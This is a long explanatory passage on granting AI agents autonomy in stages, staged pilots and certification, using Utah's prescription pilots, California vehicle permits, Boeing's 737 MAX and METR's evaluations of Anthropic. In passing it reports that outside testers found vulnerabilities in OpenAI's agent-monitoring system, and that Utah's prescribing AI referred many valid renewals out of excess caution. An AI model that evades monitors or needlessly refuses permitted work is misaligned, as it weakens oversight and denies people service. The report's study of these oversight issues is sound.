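The shop should also widen the agent's autonomy one change at a time. If it adds Spanish, gift cards and a higher payment limit in the same week and errors rise, it won't know which change to reverse. It still needs to test combinations, because a good record on Spanish claims about kettles and English claims about gift cards is only weak evidence of how the agent will handle Spanish claims about gift cards.

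Ten checks an evening come to 70 a week. If the agent normally errs on 1% of claims, a week's sample will contain three or more errors by chance about one week in 30, so three errors is a reasonable trigger for going back a stage. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the sample would reach the trigger within a week 97% of the time. By then the agent would have made about 35 bad decisions, at a cost of $1,400. A rise to 3% is harder to spot, because the sample would reach the trigger in only about a third of weeks.

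Some events should return the agent to an earlier stage immediately, even if they happen only once. For the shop, these might include a payment on a claim that mentions an injury, any use of data the agent should not have read, and a new model version from the supplier.

Reducing an agent's autonomy should require less evidence than expanding it. A false alarm takes a few days of clerks' time, and a clerk should be able to raise an alarm without first persuading a manager. But someone has to take over the agent's work. If the shop withdrew the agent from all its small refunds, the clerks would face more than 32 extra hours of work a day. A shop that has let those clerks go will be slow to admit that the agent has become unreliable.

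### How hospitals entrust work to trainee doctors

Hospitals have the same problem with every new doctor. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that supervisors entrust trainees with one well-defined piece of work at a time. He called these pieces "entrustable professional activities". For example, a trainee might work alone when taking a patient's history before an operation but still need a supervisor in the room for a difficult birth.

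The scale that grew out of this proposal usually has five levels. The trainee first watches, then acts with a supervisor present, then with one close enough to come quickly, then unsupervised, and finally supervises others. A supervisor may let a trainee try something on a particular night, but a lasting promotion is normally based on many observations by several people.

Ten Cate and colleagues list what supervisors look for besides skill, namely honesty, reliability and humility, which includes knowing one's limits and asking for help in time. Tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that AI agents have a poor record on the last of these.

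Entrusting one activity at a time transfers well to AI agents, but a promotion is less durable for an agent because a supplier can replace its model overnight. A doctor who learned to read an X-ray last year can still do it today. A faulty agent can also repeat the same mistake in a thousand cases in a morning, while a trainee's bad habit affects one patient at a time. Regulators are still interested in the comparison. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, includes a "digital residency" under state monitoring among its long-term ideas for regulating medical AI.

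### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah already has a scheme that resembles the early part of such a residency. In October 2025 the state agreed with the company Doctronic that its AI could renew prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed professional. The AI checks the patient's identity and current prescription and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

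Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed, sets out three phases of review by doctors. For the first 250 patients, doctors review the AI's decisions before any prescription reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterward. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. This replaced the rule in the signed agreement, which counts 250 patients, whatever drug they take. Medical Economics (2026) gave a different count in January, reporting that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class.

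The change matters because the original list had 192 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners. Only five were blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding if renewed wrongly. If requests had been spread evenly over the list, the first 250 would have included six or seven for blood thinners. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, doctors will review 2,250 prescriptions beforehand, 250 for each class, instead of about 250 in total.

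### What the doctors' agreement measures

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a lab result, but did not necessarily consider the renewal dangerous. They judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Overall, doctors agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions, and more than half of the disagreements were about excessive caution.

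A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If only the disputed renewals got a second look, as seems likely, this figure overstates the AI's accuracy, because a second doctor might also have objected to some that the first approved. But the State of Utah found that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so nobody should expect 100%.

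Doctronic had earlier cited a much higher figure, 99.2%, from a study of 500 urgent-care visits by phone or video. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The figure is the share of visits in which the AI's treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's. Their leading diagnoses matched in only 81% of visits, so the plans often agreed even when the diagnoses differed.

The two percentages measure different work. The 99.2% comes from comparing treatment plans for new complaints, while the 91% is the share of recommended renewals for patients with long-term conditions that a doctor would approve. The lower figure doesn't mean that the AI got worse, but the 99.2% was a poor guide to how often doctors would approve its renewals.

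Neither percentage is an error rate, because doctors in the pilot judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. They could easily approve one if the AI had never asked about an important symptom. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, mentions no serious safety incidents and rates the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. However, outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

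Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now passes on too cautiously. That would help patients, but the tuned system would approve borderline cases that the earlier version never approved. The 91% figure comes from the cautious version, so doctors would need to review the new approvals from the beginning. The state wrote in its data sheet on the results, quoted by TechTarget, that it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

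### What 250 cases can prove

If doctors found nothing wrong in 250 renewals, the 3/n bound would put the error rate below 1.2%. That still allows up to 120 bad renewals in every 10,000. Another 1,000 clean cases would lower the bound to about 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000. This may be plenty of evidence for vitamins, but it is very little for a rare and dangerous drug interaction, which might not occur even once in 1,250 cases.

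The Doctronic agreement lists what the company must measure at each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's AI to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The first test allows at most four disagreements, but a system that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would still pass it about one time in eight. The larger second test is useful for that reason.

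Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail Legion's first test and the 95% standard that Utah uses for AI systems that treat new complaints. Its 97% rate, which counts a second doctor's opinion, would meet the 95% standard. A company could pass or fail on the same cases depending on how it defines agreement. The written agreement should include that definition along with the pass mark, before anyone knows which definition the company would need to pass.

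Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into its partnership with the state. It described phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review all of them afterward. The initial 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the state treats any continuation as a new decision. Such an expiry date is useful because, if officials do nothing, the exemption ends and the ordinary law applies again.

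In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. It added that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. The first argument is reasonable for phase one if the doctors read what they approve. The second is hard to rely on without pass marks, because outsiders can't tell when Doctronic has missed a benchmark.

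Utah's later pilots, which cover new complaints, have better-defined rules for withdrawing autonomy. After a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every case in advance. In one of these pilots, Nolla Health lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then check the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after the AI issues them. After that, they will check a weekly sample.

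Nolla's pilot began in September, less than a year after Utah agreed to let an AI renew existing prescriptions. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello warned that people approve one use of AI and soon find themselves with far more of it than they had planned. This step looks defensible because acne creams are a cautious choice and Nolla starts again from full review. It would be less defensible if officials had treated Doctronic's record as evidence about Nolla's system.

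### Test miles and the safety case in California

California's rules for driverless vehicles set clearer requirements for advancing. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to operate commercially. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

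If a light vehicle has driven 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, that failure probably happens less than once every 17,000 miles. For a heavy vehicle that has driven 500,000 miles without one, the figure is once every 167,000. This is useful evidence about clumsy driving, such as braking hard for no reason or blocking a junction, but it provides almost no information about deaths. A vehicle 100 times as deadly as the average on US roads would still have about a 95% chance of driving 50,000 miles without killing anyone. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a vehicle is no deadlier than average would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 5,500 times as far.

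Most of the evidence about rare disasters therefore has to come from the safety case. For example, a company might claim that after a collision its car will never move until it has confirmed that no one is underneath. The company could support this with closed-track tests using dummies, simulated collisions from every angle, and an analysis of what happens if the impact breaks a sensor. It can learn more about this danger from a hundred staged collisions than from 50,000 miles of ordinary traffic, where the situation may never arise.

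The company that wants the permit writes the safety case, which is only as good as its list of dangers. Real driving can reveal dangers missing from that list, so both the safety case and the miles driven are needed. The shop could make a similar case for refunds by claiming that no single mistake can cost more than $125, and supporting the claim with the payment system's limit and tests in which someone tried to get around it.

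### The suspension of Cruise

A collision in 2023 shows how a regulator can take autonomy back. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's cars had driven more than a million driverless miles by then, at least 20 times what California now requires for that phase. The fault hadn't appeared in those miles because only an unusual collision would trigger it. The car dragged the pedestrian during a fallback maneuver meant to bring it to a safe stop, which works after a flat tire but can do great harm when someone is under the car.

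On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test without a driver and to operate commercially. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it went back to the first phase. The department said it acted partly for safety and partly because Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not at first showing officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown them the full video.

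The dispute about the video matters for any scheme of this kind because a regulator relies heavily on what the company reports, just as the shop relies on its supplier and its clerks. If those reports leave out the worst part of an incident, autonomy may not be reduced when it should be. Withholding evidence should therefore be grounds for reducing autonomy, even when the incident itself would have been forgivable.

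The department had already tried a smaller step in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire truck. A smaller fleet reduces the number of accidents, but it doesn't repair a fault in the remaining cars. Under the 2026 rules, the department can now also restrict where a company's vehicles go, how fast they drive and in what weather, so it can keep them off the road in fog if a fault appears only then.

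### Widening by habit

Most people who give an agent more autonomy do so without a plan. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code users with 750 sessions of experience chose full automatic approval about twice as often as newcomers. Users turned it on by changing a setting, without having to show that the agent had met a standard, and the change applied to both harmless and dangerous actions.

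This is not necessarily careless, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Many of them have probably stopped approving actions beforehand and started supervising the work as it happens. Utah's doctors will make a similar change if Doctronic reaches phase two, but they will have to review every decision and record whether they agree. A programmer may check only occasionally and intervene when something seems wrong, which leaves no count of the errors missed.

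Interrupting an agent also works badly for actions that people can't undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, or about eight in every 1,000. A user who wants to supervise less could approve the rest automatically and review those eight before the agent takes them.

The users with 750 sessions may also be unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. People for whom the agent kept failing had probably stopped using it. The trust of those who stayed may be well founded for their own projects, but it is poor evidence for a newcomer with a different project. Anthropic also notes that manual approval is the default in Claude Code, so some of the increase may come from users changing the settings to what they had always preferred.

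Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy people give them. This gap probably exists for reversible coding work, because mistakes do little harm and the programmer can test the result. The case for a gap is weaker for work like issuing large refunds, where mistakes are expensive and harder to detect.

People may also give agents more latitude than the settings suggest. Someone who approves nearly every prompt, as most testers in Anthropic's later experiment did even with a dangerous command, has in practice given the agent most of the autonomy that the manual setting was meant to withhold. Part of the apparent overhang would then reflect the settings more than what agents get to do. A better test would randomly assign similar projects to different levels of autonomy and compare the errors and harm.

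In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans after comparing it with manual review. That comparison made the step more deliberate than a user's gradual change of habit. Anthropic also reported that business customers who adopted the mode delivered about 25% more code changes. But it widened autonomy for many projects at once based on pooled results, so a team whose agent can reach a live customer database still has to decide whether those results apply to its own project.

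### Certificates that software can check

A team that sets an agent's limits carefully needs to record them and the reasons for them, or the next engineer may widen them without knowing why they were there. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that states the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions and tools in a specific environment. An outside body would issue it after examining the developer's evidence.

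Tuan and Sanyal, who proposed the operational envelope, suggest a related "trust certificate" that records the results of pre-deployment testing in a form other software can read. That software could then enforce a limit on autonomy. The refund agent's certificate might list the model version and the tools, allow L5 for English claims up to $125 and L4 for everything else, record 30 errors in 3,000 claims, and expire after 90 days. The payment system could check the certificate before each refund and send the claim to a clerk if the agent's model no longer matched it or it had expired.

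A digital signature on the certificate proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tests were any good. A program that checks only the signature and the date will also accept a cancelled certificate until it expires. To prevent this, the payment system has to check a current list of cancelled certificates, or the issuer has to make each certificate last only a few hours and stop renewing it when something goes wrong.

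This kind of frequent renewal resembles what security engineers call continuous authorization. Traditionally, an official at the US Department of Defense approves a software system for a fixed period, often three years, even though the software may change every week. In 2022 the department set out an alternative for teams that continuously monitor their security controls, can defend against attacks as they happen, and build software through an approved process. Their approval stays in force as long as they meet those conditions.

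An AI agent's permission would likewise last only while the evidence stays good. The nightly sample of ten refunds would feed into the agent's certificate, and three errors in a week would suspend L5 automatically. This works better for some kinds of evidence than others. A program can confirm every minute that the payment limit is still $125, but it can't tell whether the agent treated a customer fairly. That part of the authorization is only as current as the clerk's last check.

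Changes to the agent need their own rule. If every edit cancels the certificate, people will stop making useful repairs or stop reporting them, but if no edit does, the certificate will soon describe an agent that no longer exists. The shop could allow a spelling correction in the agent's greeting without a new trial, but require a trial of any new tool on the claims where the agent might use it.

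A new model version could change the agent's decision on any claim, so the shop should treat the certificate as lapsed. It can replay its 3,000 saved claims overnight to catch obvious faults before the new version pays anyone. Then a clerk can check 100 random decisions each evening for five days and renew the certificate if there are no more than eight errors. The checks take a little over three hours an evening. The supplier has to announce the update and keep the old version available until the checks are finished. The shop should get both promises in writing before it gives the agent access to the refund account.

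## Who should certify an agent's competence

A certificate for the refund agent is only as reliable as the judgment of whoever issues it. The shop could certify the agent itself, accept the supplier's word or pay an outsider to assess it. The shop first has to work out what the certificate should cover, because people often treat approval of an AI model as approval of everything built on it.

### The model, the agent and the deployment

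A company such as Anthropic trains a model and sells access to thousands of businesses. A supplier adds instructions, tools and scaffolding to turn the model into a refund agent. A shop deploys it by connecting the agent to the shop's orders, customers, refund policy and bank account. Somebody could certify the model, the agent or the deployment, and each certificate would need different evidence.

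Suppose an evaluator finds that the model follows written policies well, and the supplier measures a 1% error rate at ten pilot shops. Neither result would reveal that this shop's order system shows deliveries a day late, or that its staff connected the refund tool to a $500,000 account with no daily cap. The same agent might also be fine for a shop that sells $40 kettles but too risky for a jeweler that sells $5,000 rings, because at a 1% error rate the expected loss per refund is $0.40 for the kettles and $50 for the rings.

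US aviation regulators similarly issue separate certifications for an aircraft's design, each aircraft built to it, and the airline that flies it. An airline doesn't have to test the wing again, but it must show that it can maintain and crew the plane. The shop can likewise rely on a good model evaluation for some questions, such as how susceptible the model is to hidden instructions, and focus its own effort on its customers and payment system. A new model version puts all three approvals in doubt, while a change to the shop's refund policy affects only the last.

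### Seven possible certifiers

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, but there are at least seven candidates for the job. The ratings below are rough because a good evaluator may know more than a careless supplier.

| Certifier | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Speed | Liability if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or supplier | Deep on the model or agent, thin on each customer's work | Full, apart from customers' systems | Low | Days | Often limited by contract |
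| Deploying organization | Deep on the work, thin on the model | Its own records | Low, because it wants the savings | Days | Bears its own losses and answers to customers |
| User | Own cases and preferences | What the screen shows | Fairly high | Seconds | Bears own losses |
| Independent evaluator | Testing methods and many agents | What the developer allows | Depends on who chooses and pays | Weeks to months | Little beyond reputation |
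| Professional body | What good work in its field looks like | Members' experience | High toward suppliers, low toward members | Years to write a standard | Little |
| Insurer | Losses across many customers | What applicants disclose | Fairly high | Weeks | Pays claims up to a limit |
| Government | Broad, but with few specialists | Can compel disclosure | High unless it grows close to the industry | Months to years | Rarely pays |

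The best argument for having the supplier certify the agent is that it can pool evidence. One shop would need about 240 days to collect the 4,800 error-free large claims that would justify letting the agent pay such claims on its own. Sixty similar shops using the same agent would collect them in four days. But the supplier profits when the agent passes, and it decides which results anyone else sees.

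The shop knows what its own errors cost and can check each day's refunds the next morning. But it also wants to spend less on clerks, and few shops employ anyone who can work out how long a trial should be. A user has the strongest claim to judge matters of taste, such as how a reply should sound, but sees too few cases to estimate an error rate, as Yue did in her weeks with her test inbox.

An independent evaluator can compare many agents by the same method and gains nothing from their sale, though it may see only what the developer chooses to show. A professional body can define competent work in a field such as medicine or accounting, which a general software tester can't do. But its members may be competing with the agent for that work, which could make them too strict.

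Insurers have a financial reason to judge agents accurately because they pay when they are wrong. However, they care mainly about the losses their policies cover, which probably don't include a customer's loss when the agent refuses a valid $40 claim. A government can demand evidence, stop an unsafe system and act for people who never signed a contract. Its main weakness is that it may lack the specialists to use those powers, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

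### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees make some certification decisions on its behalf. It delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the 737 MAX to a unit of Boeing employees. Two of the planes then crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed on the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it.

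The most useful account of the certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing had originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. Boeing didn't update some of the certification documents to match. A description of MCAS also disappeared from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs wasn't fully aware of what the software did.

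The same thing could easily happen with an AI agent. A supplier might get its refund agent approved with a $125 limit, raise the limit to $2,000 for a big customer, and never go back to the evaluator because the software is otherwise the same.

Most aviation authorities delegate, because manufacturers employ experts that regulators lack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key parts of the plane. The reviewers also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

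The House Transportation Committee was harsher than the international review, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight" and saying that the FAA had been captured by Boeing, the company it regulated. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so the international review is probably the safer guide to how much blame the FAA deserves, but both reports found that oversight failed. The committee had already pointed to inherent conflicts of interest among Boeing employees authorized to do certification work in its preliminary findings (House Transportation Committee, 2020).

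The Senate Commerce Committee described a direct conflict of this kind. An employee named Kucera had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while also preparing the same engines to pass, which he said crossed a line. The shop would create a smaller version of this conflict if the manager who bought the refund agent also graded its trial.

Boeing and the FAA both said the plane's certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant plane can crash twice in five months, something is wrong with the rules. Khlaaf makes a related point about AI. Engineers distinguish between what a system's owner wants it to do and what it must avoid doing to others, and a system can meet the first kind of requirement while failing the second. If the shop requires a photograph of every damaged item, for example, an agent that refuses a blind customer who can't take one has done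 what the shop asked, and a certifier who checks only the shop's requirements would pass it.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The FAA also can't hand over decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately to a nose-down push, but the crews on the two flights didn't respond as expected.

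Since 2019 the FAA itself had also issued the final certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks. This returns autonomy to a certifier in stages, and much the same procedure would suit an AI supplier that has lost a customer's trust.

The Boeing 737 MAX case is good evidence that self-certification needs an outsider who understands the product. It doesn't show that delegation is generally worse than certification by government staff, because two crashes are too few to establish that and the FAA's system had gone more than ten years with only one passenger death on a US airline. Suppliers of AI agents usually have less oversight than Boeing did, because for most uses no regulator has to approve the agent.

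### Can outsiders keep up?

The strongest reply to the Boeing case is that AI changes too quickly for outside approval. A new aircraft takes years to certify and then flies for decades. If a supplier replaces its refund agent's model every two months and an outside evaluation takes eleven weeks, each version will be replaced before it can be certified.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows a delay in outside evaluation. It covers the models Anthropic had on July 15 but came out on November 5, about 16 weeks later. METR also had far better access than most evaluators get.

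Some outside work is much quicker. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee did the same at Anthropic earlier in the year, with similar results. Insiders had evidently missed some flaws in these systems despite knowing more about them.

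An outsider also doesn't need to repeat every test. Suppose the supplier tests each new version overnight on 3,000 saved claims and reports a 1% error rate. An auditor could pick 200 of those decisions at random and check them again, which takes under seven hours at two minutes each. If the auditor objects whenever six or more are wrong, a supplier whose true error rate is 5% will be caught about 94% of the time, and an honest one will be wrongly accused less than 2% of the time. The auditor still has to check that the saved claims resemble the shop's own claims.

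Pace is therefore a reason to let suppliers run the tests, but a weak reason to let only them see the results. Access to data is a harder problem, because the auditor can grade 200 decisions only if the supplier hands them over.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent evidence on what an outsider gains from access. METR was measuring how much faster Anthropic now improves its models rather than whether an agent is competent, but any evaluator who depends on a developer for evidence will face similar problems.

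Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff did the work inside the company between August 12 and October 29, together putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

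The access changed what the public could learn. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below a doubling and it said it might plausibly have passed that point. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a pace 1.97 times as fast. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold, a correction nobody could have made from the public report alone.

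Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. But readers can't check the reasoning themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR looked at. Brinsa notes that the company could decline individual requests, although METR got better access than it had expected. METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself. It had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

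Anthropic has reasonable grounds for secrecy. A certifier that knows everything about a developer is an attractive target for thieves, and METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. By October, Anthropic had given a team from METR access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks.

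Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sit inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) thinks this arrangement can't work, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

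Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop Anthropic from doing anything. There is less support for the charge that METR is too close to the company to criticize it. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and three months later the company gave METR access for the larger assessment. Still, METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access, and outsiders can't tell whether it has ever softened its criticism for that reason.

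A shop reading an evaluator's report on its refund agent should ask for the kind of disclosures METR made: how many cases the evaluator saw, what the supplier removed, and which planned checks never happened. If the supplier cancelled the check on injury claims, knowing that matters more to the shop than the average score.

### What governments require now

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal requirements. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and AI in medical devices. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it. The organization that uses the system must assign supervision to people with the training and authority to do it.

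The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for most of the listed uses, but an outside body has to take part in some cases, including certain biometric systems and many regulated products such as medical devices. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the shop would have to set its own standard anyway.

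Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorize it and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. The company must show that it is of good repute and can afford to meet its obligations. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability for AI agents, uses the Act as a case study and proposes a scale of autonomy to help decide who should be liable when an agent causes harm.

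This approach would remove a common excuse in the refund case, where the shop blames the supplier, the supplier blames the model's developer, and the developer points to its terms of use. It works less well when the shop can change the agent's instructions or connect new tools, because the responsible company would have to answer for changes it never saw. The contract could make the supplier responsible only for the configuration it approved.

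The United States has no general certification for agents. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. With early access, the government can catch a model that helps people build weapons, but it can't check whether a particular shop has connected the model to a bank account sensibly. The pilots in Utah and the vehicle permits in California are closer to certifying a deployment.

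Singapore's guidance is the most specific to agents. In a voluntary framework published in January 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organizations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deployment, name the people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. The framework resembles the staged procedure for the refund agent, but each organization judges its own evidence.

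None of these governments has an official who would certify that an ordinary business agent can work unsupervised. The closest thing on the market is AIUC-1, a standard for agents published in 2025 by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It combines an outside audit and technical tests with access to insurance. It's too new for anyone to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

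### Who pays, and who checks the certifier

Whoever pays a certifier can usually replace it. A supplier that hires several honest evaluators can publish the most flattering report and withhold the rest, just as it can with its own trials. If it also learns which evaluators are lenient, it can hire those and get even more flattering reports.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone repeat a sample of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several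 things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging whether an agent treated a customer fairly, but suppliers could copy all three changes.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In August, METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. That makes it less dependent on any one developer, but donations on that scale won't pay for evaluating every refund agent on the market. An industry body or government could collect a small fee on each sale and distribute the money to support more evaluators, without letting the supplier choose among them.

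Job prospects can also bias evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such cases will be common in a field with few experts and a handful of rich employers. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they have assessed would help more than disclosure alone.

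Someone also has to judge whether the certifier is competent. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise in how tests of advanced models go wrong and should not own shares in the company. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. But a developer that sets the qualifications for its own evaluators has some influence over who qualifies.

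A regulator or trade association could test an evaluator by giving it an agent with known faults. It could plant 20 faults in a refund agent, such as a rule that ignores the return deadline on Sundays, and count how many the evaluator finds. An evaluator that finds 18 deserves more trust than one that finds six, whatever its credentials. The people running the test must be competent too, so there is always someone else to check. Publishing the methods and results at least lets customers and rival evaluators notice when something is wrong.

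### Could liability replace approval?

Some certification would be unnecessary if companies paid for the harm their agents do. A shop would then have its own reasons to test its agent, buy better software or keep a clerk, and nobody would have to guess in advance which agents were safe. This works fairly well for a mistaken $2,000 refund, because the parties can identify the error, the loss is large enough to pursue, and the shop or supplier can afford to pay.

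Liability works badly for small losses spread over many people. If the agent wrongly refuses ten valid $40 claims a day, customers lose $146,000 a year in total, but none has much reason to sue over $40. A regulator or consumer group would have to act for all of them, and would need records that only the shop holds.

It also fails when the harm is greater than the company's assets. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 million accident, and a $10,000 annual test would prevent it. The test is worth the money, because it avoids an expected $20,000 of harm. But a company with only $500,000 can't lose more than that, so the test would save it an expected $500, and a company that cares only about money would skip it.

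Compulsory insurance can fix that incentive. An insurer with $20 million at risk would charge at least $20,000 a year for the untested agent and could charge far less for the tested one, so the company would save money by testing. British law already uses insurers this way for self-driving cars. The car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to work out whose software failed.

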